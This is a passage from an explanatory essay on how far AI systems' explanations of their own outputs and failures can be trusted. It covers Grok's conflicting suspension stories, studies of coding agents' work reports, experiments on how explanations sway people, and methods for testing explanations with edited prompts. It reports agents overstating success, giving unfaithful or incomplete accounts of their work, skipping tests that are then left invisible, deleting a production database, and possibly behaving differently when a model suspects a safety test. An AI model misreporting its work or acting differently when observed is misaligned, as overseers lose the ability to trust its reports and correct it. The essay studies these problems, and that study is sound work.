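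AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) and Gizmodo (2025) collected its answers, which included the following:

- X had suspended it for inappropriate posts, which xAI had since removed.
- The suspension followed its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza.
- An update in July had loosened its filters, and its blunter replies had then triggered flags for hate speech.
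- Users had flagged incorrect answers.
- A technical bug was responsible.
- There had been no suspension, and the story was probably misinformation.

Some of these answers are compatible, since posts about Gaza could have triggered flags for hate speech and xAI could have removed them as inappropriate. But the last answer, which denied the suspension, contradicts all the others, so Grok gave at least one false account. That answer also called the suspension a rumour, which suggests that the user had asked whether the story was true rather than what had caused the suspension.

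Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." He was probably right that Grok lacked this information, though he had an interest in playing down the incident and AFP found no official explanation. The decision to suspend an account happens outside the language model, so the model's activations contain no record of it. Unless someone gave Grok the moderation record, its explanations could only be guesses or repeat what other people had posted.

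The political explanation spread anyway. The New Arab's headline, *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025), presented it as the cause. Gizmodo reported that X had vaguely blamed "inappropriate posts". AFP found no official explanation, and the same phrase appears in one of Grok's replies, so the statement attributed to X may have been the chatbot's own guess.

Grok also told an AFP reporter that Musk and xAI were "censoring me" and constantly changing its settings to avoid upsetting advertisers. A company could do this, and employees or internal documents could confirm it. Grok's statement is almost no evidence that it happened, because Grok had no more access to xAI's meetings than the reporter did.

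### From single cases to rates

The Replit and Grok incidents show that deployed systems sometimes give false accounts of failures, and that journalists and users repeat them. The PocketOS confession may be entirely accurate, but Crane relied on it without being able to check the reasons it gave. We can't tell from these incidents how often such accounts are wrong, because an agent that correctly explains a small mistake isn't news. The reports also don't establish the true causes of the failures, because nobody published an experiment that isolated them.

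Even the basic facts in such reports can go out of date. Crane wrote that PocketOS had lost three months of data, but Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery.

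Studies of ordinary coding sessions give a better idea of frequency. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agents' reports on their work with records of the sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They call these claims unfaithful, but the claims are about what the agent did or established, not about what drove its output.

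To see what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers also examined cases where a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted a problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the service was healthy but still running the old version. Replit's agent, by contrast, exaggerated its failure when Lemkin confronted it.

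About 7% of the claims presented an unproven cause as established. For example, an agent blamed silent audio on one software component, although its tests had not ruled out the others. The researchers could not classify another 56 claims because the records didn't show what had happened.

Software can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the session's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The test excluded claims that could be neither confirmed nor refuted from the records.

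An accurate report can still omit most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A reader with only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log, whether or not the session later needed human correction. An investigator should therefore expect omissions like the missing token in the PocketOS confession even after an uneventful session.

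## Experiments on people who read explanations

Crane and some of the journalists who covered Grok took a system's account of a failure as evidence. In controlled experiments on how explanations affect readers' judgement, researchers have mostly shown people a question, a model's answer and its reasons, then asked whether they accept the answer. These experiments therefore test explanations as arguments for an answer, not as claims about what caused it.

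In some experiments, the explanations can't show why the model gave an answer, because the researchers chose the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT which answer to explain, whether right or wrong.

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step working and links to sources encouraged this belief. The people who rejected it knew a lot about language models, and one of them said that ChatGPT instead describes "how a normal person would reach the answer".

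The harmful effects in these studies probably carry over to claims about what caused a model's output. If a longer text makes people more confident in an argument, it is likely to make them more confident in such a claim too. The benefits are less likely to carry over, because readers can often check an argument against the question, but can't check what caused an output without running the model again. Hong and Roth's study, in which people did have to predict a model's answers, fits this expectation. Explanations made the participants much more confident but only two percentage points more accurate.

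### Confidence without better judgement

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Models from OpenAI and Google answered multiple-choice or trivia questions, then explained their answers. Participants saw the explanation but not the probability that the model assigned to its answer.

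The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, some questions came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words, and others with only a short statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with short statements.

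The wording of the statements was more useful. The researchers had varied it between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", regardless of the model's own probability. When they analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match that probability, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they did with ordinary explanations. No participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its probability, so the benefit still needs a direct test.

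Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. The students chose a panel first on their own, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
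|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made the students more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy improved because of the AI's answer, which did not raise their confidence. The study was small, and some of the explanations were heatmaps of the image instead of text.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

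In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
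| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The links were real and mostly accurate, unlike those some chatbots give.

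Whether explanations improve people's accuracy overall depends on how often the model is right. Showing people only an explanation, rather than only links, raised their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when Theta was wrong. At these rates, the model must be right more than about 75% of the time for explanations to give better results than links, assuming people would treat a more accurate model the same way. A hospital with a very accurate model might therefore make fewer mistakes overall by showing explanations, even though its doctors would catch fewer of the model's errors.

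Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect without making people much more sceptical than they were with no explanation. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

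### Explanations compared with probabilities

Cohen and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, in which five groups of 20 people each solved ten visual puzzles. Four of the groups saw an AI system's answers, six right and four wrong. One of these groups also read an explanation that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave for each answer, and another saw the probability that a model assigned to each option.

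People who read explanations rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%). Those who saw probabilities did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%). But the explanation group followed right answers more often (84.2% against 75.8%), so overall accuracy was similar.

These figures attracted attention as evidence that explanations stop people noticing errors. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version was titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and stated that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". A revision in August 2026 changed the title and reported that the differences in recovery from errors between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the kind of support made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 5.5% of the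 time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

A result that close to the threshold doesn't show that explanations and probabilities work equally well. The two groups also saw answers from different models to separately chosen puzzles, which is a bigger problem. The probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for this kind of puzzle, and its mistakes may have been easier to spot than Claude's. DCNet also often spread its probabilities over several options, which would have shown people that its answer was uncertain.

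### Doctors and other professionals

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The ranges cover cases where its explanation was sound and cases where it contained errors.

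| Format of the advice | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

In the step-by-step format, GPT-4 wrote a chain of thought leading to its diagnosis. Radiologists who read it were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

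Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise its errors. The comparison with ranked lists supports this, but radiologists who saw the reasoning matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw bare diagnoses. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with four wrong diagnoses instead of five. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for accuracy, but no significant advantage in one limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

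The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they gave the same diagnosis in 90.8% of cases where its step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% of cases where the reasoning was flawed.

Wrong advice can sway experts even when it comes without reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

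Adding explanations has not reliably prevented the harm from biased recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit physicians got from a model, and that adding a chain of thought didn't restore it.

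Evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that a language model's recommendations improved their decisions when they came without explanations. Written explanations made the evaluators more likely to follow the same recommendations but did not improve their decisions.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

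Citations can make doctors less likely to resist a wrong answer, although links helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first on their own. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

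Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians' judgements of the passages were useful on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting passage, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't.

Physicians who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it when a passage seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when a passage seemed to support it. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

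There were only 48 such decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. That could produce the same pattern even if the citations had no effect.

### The cost of checking

Reading an explanation carefully takes effort, and people may skip it if accepting the answer is easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh this effort against the benefit of getting the task right. If so, an explanation should reduce mistakes when it makes checking the answer easy compared with doing the task alone. In a maze, for example, checking a proposed route can be much quicker than finding one.

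Their experiments, which SmarterArticles describes as five studies with 731 people solving mazes, supported the idea. When the researchers made the task harder, people used the explanations more and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. Offering a bonus for correct work also reduced overreliance. Participants were willing to give up money for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

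The last experiment by Cohen and colleagues fits this account. They gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Again, six answers were right and four were wrong.

| What came with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
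| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations worked best on the LSAT questions, where only the people who read them did better than the model's own 60%. An LSAT question is a short argument in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. A reader checking a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle has to turn the words back into shapes. The probabilities helped less than they did on the puzzles because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

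Cohen and colleagues caution that the model, the style of explanation and the quality of the probabilities all changed along with the task. The prompts also differed, since Claude had to explain only the option it thought best for each puzzle, while ChatGPT-5 had to comment on every option for each LSAT question. Those extra comments could have given readers a reason to consider the right answer when the model had chosen a wrong one. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so at least one set is probably wrong.

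*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a separate study of people answering questions with an AI partner, found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. This also suggests that readers benefit from reasons they can check immediately.

### Features that help readers catch errors

An explanation can also help by including the case against the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations that argued only for the answer with explanations that argued for and against it. When the answer was wrong, the odds that a reader accepted it were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided version. If half the readers accepted a wrong answer after reading both sides, about 63% would accept it after reading only the case for it. Readers still rated the one-sided explanations as more helpful, so a developer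 who relied on these ratings would choose the version that misled people more.

Counterarguments may work best when people are already inclined to agree with the model. Srinivasan (2025) tested an assistant that argued against its own answer when the user's trust was high and gave supporting reasons when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses.

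However, listing alternatives doesn't always stop readers from accepting a wrong answer. When GPT-4 gave radiologists a ranked list of five diagnoses and the first was wrong, they chose that diagnosis far more often than with the other formats. The list included a reason for each diagnosis but none against the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may also look complete, which would discourage doctors from considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

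The evidence favours explanations that point to something the reader can check immediately, include reasons to doubt the answer, and express confidence only when the model is likely to be right. Longer explanations don't help, and neither do citations that are merely on the right subject. Readers also can't rely on how convincing an explanation seems, because in the earlier prediction tests this had almost no correlation with how well the explanation predicted the model's answers.

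Readers could check a causal claim more easily if the explanation included a specific change to the input and the answer the model should then give, because they could try that change in a new conversation.

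## How to check an explanation and what to use it for

Few explanations come with a test of this kind, so people who want to rely on one usually have to design the test themselves. They need to be able to run the model many times on prompts of their choice, but they don't need access to its activations. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Turn the explanation into a claim that could fail. "The variable names misled me" becomes "with other names, this mistake would be much rarer".
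2. Write down rival explanations, including dull ones such as the order of the options.
3. Choose a yes/no question that decides whether a single response shows the behaviour, and keep it fixed from then on.
4. Run the original prompt again many times, each time in a new conversation, to measure the behaviour rate.
5. Change one factor at a time. Start with the factor the explanation names, then change the ones the rivals name. Run each version as often as the original.
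6. Compare the behaviour rates.
7. Keep the claim if its edit changed the rate and the rivals' edits didn't. Revise it if the results fit a narrower or different claim, and drop it if its own edit made no difference.

Rival explanations are easy to produce because a language model can suggest them. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to come up with a roughly correct cause for a surprising behaviour.

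### The misread function, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line script that animates rain, and they give the full record of their tests on its randomNum function. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Gemma usually worked through these operations correctly, but then gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11.

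Suppose a model misdescribes a range in a script and, when a user asks why, attributes the mistake to the names "max" and "min". If that explanation is right, the mistake should be much rarer with other names. Alternatively, the rest of the script may have confused the model, or the model may have noticed the oddity but avoided pointing out a bug. The yes/no question for each response is whether it describes the range as ending at or near "max".

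| Change to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "max" and "min" become "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| "max" and "min" become "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
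| A comment explains what the two inputs do | 73% |
| The user asks the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The first renaming supports the claim, and the other renamings make it more precise. Changing either name alone removed most of the mistakes, so the model was reacting to the pair. The names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest the two ends of a range, still produced the mistake more than half the time. This is good evidence that the meaning of the names misled the model, not just the particular words "max" and "min".

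The rival explanation about the rest of the script fails, because the mistake was just as common without it. The record should list the rival explanation about avoiding bugs as unresolved. It currently lists it as refuted, because the model still made the mistake 43% of the time when asked to look for bugs. But that request halved the mistake rate, and a drop of 44 points is too large to be chance. The drop doesn't show that the model had been holding back, though, because the request may have made it read more carefully.

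### How many samples to draw

A measured behaviour rate would come out a little differently if someone drew the samples again. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n samples, it is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The result is largest when both rates are near one half. With 30 samples per prompt, it is then √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) = 0.129, or about 13 percentage points. With 10 samples, it is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or about 22 points. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so reducing it from 13 points to about 6 takes 120 per prompt.

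A difference smaller than about two standard errors could easily be chance. When rates are near one half, that threshold is 26 points with 30 samples and 45 points with 10. In the randomNum case, the rate fell 83 points, from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. The standard error was 7 points, so the drop was nearly 12 standard errors. The rate was about 14 points lower with a comment added, but the standard error was 10 points, so the comment may have had no effect.

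This arithmetic helps explain the study's thresholds. With 30 samples, the 50-point change that counts as an effect is nearly four standard errors. The 15-point limit for "no effect" is less reliable, because if an edit really lowers a rate from 65% to 35%, 30 samples will still show a drop of 15 points or less about 11% of the time. The researchers left out results between the two thresholds, and someone checking a single explanation should treat them as undecided or draw more samples.

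Trying many edits also makes it more likely that one will appear to matter by chance. If 12 edits do nothing and each has a 5% chance of appearing to matter, the chance that at least one does is roughly 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this mistake. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs of brain activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. To avoid this mistake, the checker can rerun the most promising edit on fresh samples and report how many edits they tried.

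The original prompt needs fresh samples too, because people ask for explanations of outputs that surprised them, and some surprising outputs are flukes. If the behaviour appears in only one of 30 new samples, the explanation may attribute a mostly chance result to some detail of the prompt.

### An automated version

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline that carries out these steps without a person. It has four stages:

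- Sample: The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
- Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. It passes on behaviours that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30% of responses, and writes the yes/no question for each.
- Investigate: An agent runs 10 to 15 experiments on edited prompts. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes/no question for every response.
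- Verify: A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. The researchers averaged five such scores and kept investigations that reached 8.

An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. In the more thorough version, screening cost $0.20 on average, the experiments $0.96 and verification $0.75. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study, which the researchers hosted on their own servers. Someone with one explanation to check can skip the screening. Testing ten edits and the original prompt, with 30 samples each, takes 330 responses.

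The researchers rely only on the measured effect of each edit, because many of the pipeline's written explanations are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause. They also dropped claims with vague mechanisms, such as a loose association between the elements of a story and a character's name. This removed between a third and two-thirds of the claims, depending on the model studied. Much of what models do may therefore lack the clear causes that their explanations usually give.

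### Edits that mislead

An edit can change more than one thing. Deleting a paragraph to remove one fact also shortens the prompt and may remove other facts. Karvonen and colleagues gave a model the original and edited prompts, but not the results, and had it describe the difference and flag any edit that changed several factors. About a tenth of the edits failed this check. A person can do the same by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the results to list everything that changed.

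The effect of even a one-word edit can have more than one explanation. In one case from the study, a user asked Gemma for a script introduction to the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote about an actor's secret donations to charity. When the researchers changed "Crew" to "Fans", the charity story disappeared. They concluded that Gemma had read "gave" as literal giving because a crew is a definite group of recipients. But giving the fans more than they expected is also a common way to praise a performance, so "Fans" may have changed the story by suggesting that meaning. Trying "producers" and "neighbours" as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

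Changing one factor at a time can also make a factor that matters look irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for behaviour with several causes that are each enough to produce it. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in 27 of 30 samples for a 60-year-old with chest pain. The count is 26 if the pain is removed, and also 26 if the age is changed to 40 instead. If it falls to 4 when both change, either factor alone was enough. The randomNum mistake showed the opposite pattern, because it needed both names and changing either one nearly removed it. Changing two suspected factors together as well as separately distinguishes these patterns.

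Some behaviour changes with almost any edit to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after small changes to the prompt. If an explanation attributes the name Sarah to one phrase, removing that phrase will appear to confirm the explanation, even though removing any other phrase would also change the name. A control edit, such as rewording a sentence that no explanation mentions, can reveal this problem. If the control edit changes how often Sarah appears as much as removing the phrase does, the test gives no evidence about the phrase. The researchers also had an agent redo each edit from a short description of it, and about 90% of the effects reappeared.

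### Why asking again does not confirm an answer

A reason that a model gives every time it is asked can still be wrong. In another case from the study, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed this to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Picking two shows at random would include it about 4 times in 30, so its popularity gave it no visible advantage there.

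The show is equally famous wherever it appears on the list, so the model could give fame as the reason every time even if fame didn't influence the output. Disagreement between the replies is still a useful warning, because they can't all be complete accounts of the same output. Any new reasons in the replies can also be added to the list of rival explanations.

### Self-explanations as a shortlist

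Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this combination in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. A shop might need to know whether entries for a "Nikon D850" and a "Nikon D750" refer to one camera. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B to match records from ten datasets. With each answer, the models scored how much each part of the records had mattered and proposed a change that would flip the answer.

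The explanations depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers tried a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with ten worked examples, then compared how each model ranked the fields of the same records under the three prompts. The correlation between rankings was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the parts that a model had scored highest and measured how quickly its matching got worse. They summarised this in a score where lower is better, because removing the parts that really matter should make the matching worse early on. They ran the same tests on specialised tools that identify the important parts by altering the records and rerunning the model.

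| Test, on whole fields | Self-explanations | Tools that rerun the model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Proposed changes that flipped the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The second row makes the tools look better than they are. One of them, CERTA, copies values from another record until the answer flips, so its score of 100% is almost guaranteed. The first row is a fairer comparison, and the tools still do clearly better there.

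Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas, though some replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different methods for different records. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb and said that it had not run a formal algorithm. The researchers call Claude's account the most transparent. It was more modest, but nobody tested whether Claude followed the rule it described, and repeating the description 20 times doesn't show that it did.

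The specialised tools need a lot of computation because they run the model again for every altered record. The researchers therefore built a hybrid, Ellmer, which collects self-explanations from all three prompts, keeps the parts that the explanations name most often and uses a tool to test only those. The shortlist starts with half of the fields, or with five words if the explanation is about single words. If the scores of the chosen parts add up to too little, Ellmer lengthens the list.

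Ellmer's explanations were nearly as good as those from the full search. The paper reports a saving of up to tenfold in its summary and ten- to a hundredfold in its results. The models' rankings were poor, but their lists of candidates were good enough to search. Teofili and colleagues don't compare Ellmer with a shortlist drawn at random or written by another model, so some of the saving may come simply from searching less. Either way, experiments decide between the candidates that the explanation supplies.

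### Agents that test hypotheses about components

Testing a claim about what happens inside a network requires replacing a component's activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language model agents can do this. They used 84 small networks built to do known tasks such as counting or sorting, so they knew what each of the 163 components did.

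The agent HyVE observes a component of a network, writes a hypothesis about its role and designs an intervention to test it. If the test contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The agent worked out the network's overall task in 83% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% with GPT-5.4 and 25% with a smaller Qwen model.

The hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always followed from their observations, but testing was the weak step. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, but its tests often didn't cover the whole hypothesis. When the researchers removed the testing step, Claude's success rate fell from 75% to 65% and Gemini's from 83% to 69%.

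Agents may also skip the test if nobody requires it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, so readers couldn't tell from its final answers that about half were untested. Anyone who has an agent check an explanation should ask for the edited prompts or interventions and the counts, and read those before the conclusion.

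### When no clean edit exists

Suppose a model refuses to leak confidential data during a safety test and explains that it wanted to protect the customers. It may instead have refused because it suspected a test. To check, we would have to remove the suspicion and change nothing else, but we can't do that by deleting a phrase from the prompt. Making the scenario more realistic might reduce the suspicion, but it also changes the scenario's details, its length and perhaps how serious the leak appears.

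Researchers can still collect weaker evidence by making several imperfect edits with different side effects. One version might replace an obviously invented company name, another might add routine emails, and a third might remove a suspiciously convenient password. Control versions would make changes of similar size that don't affect realism. If the model leaks more often in all the realistic versions but not in the controls, the most likely common cause is that the edits made it less suspicious of being tested. Telling the model that it is in a test is less useful, because this shows how it behaves when it knows, but not whether it had guessed.

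Researchers with access to the model's activations can look there for signs that it suspected a test. Tools that only read activations didn't improve predictions of behaviour in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, so any sign these tools find still needs to be confirmed. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. If the model leaks data when researchers weaken a pattern associated with being tested, but not when they make equally large changes to unrelated patterns, the first pattern probably contributed to its refusal to leak data.

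Such methods also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple classifier on its activations. The classifier could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive. A detector of suspicion should therefore do clearly better on the real model than on a randomised copy.

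If these methods don't settle whether the model suspected it was being tested, the report on the test should say so. The model's denial is weak evidence unless someone has shown that it admits such suspicions when it has them. A developer deciding whether to release the model should then allow for the possibility that it will behave worse in real use than in the test.

### Matching the use to the evidence

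Debugging needs the least evidence that an explanation is right, because acting on a wrong one does little harm. A programmer can act on Gemma's explanation about variable names without checking it first, by renaming them and seeing whether the mistake goes away. If it does, the fix works even if the stated reason was slightly wrong. The main risk is stopping at the first fix that seems to work, so it helps to measure how often the mistake occurs before and after the change.

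An auditor shouldn't count a model's explanation as evidence. To report that a hiring model favours one gender, the auditor needs the edited applications, the number of samples, the behaviour rates and the edits that had no effect. As the nurse example showed, a model's statement that it ignored gender doesn't prove that it did. The auditor also has to test more than one prompt before describing a general habit. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model that was converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, which supports a claim about MATLAB but not about code conversion in general.

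An incident report should build its timeline from logs that other software recorded, and label the agent's account of its own reasons as unverified. Investigators can replay the session in a copy of the system, changing one factor at a time, but this is difficult when the failure is rare. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 1,000, 30 replays without any change have a 97% chance of showing no deletion, so investigators usually can't tell whether a change prevented it. The pipeline avoids this problem by ignoring behaviour that appears in less than 30% of responses. Investigators may learn more by measuring an earlier, more common step, such as how often the agent uses an access token found in an unrelated file.

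A doctor with one patient can mostly judge the model's explanation as an argument, but its claim about what caused the advice matters when the doctor doubts one of the inputs. If a blood pressure reading may be wrong, the doctor can run the profile several times with each plausible value to see whether the advice depends on it, which is more reliable than asking the model. A hospital choosing a system needs to run the same tests on many of its own patients' profiles, including types of patient rare in published datasets. It also needs to see how its doctors respond to the explanations, since persuasive text can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

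### Reasons for decisions about people

When a model helps a lender refuse someone a loan, the applicant can't rerun the model, but the law in some places requires the lender to give reasons. In the United States, section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the lender's statement to be specific and give the principal reasons (quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

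The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9* (August 2026 version), requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one with an unclear connection to credit risk, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

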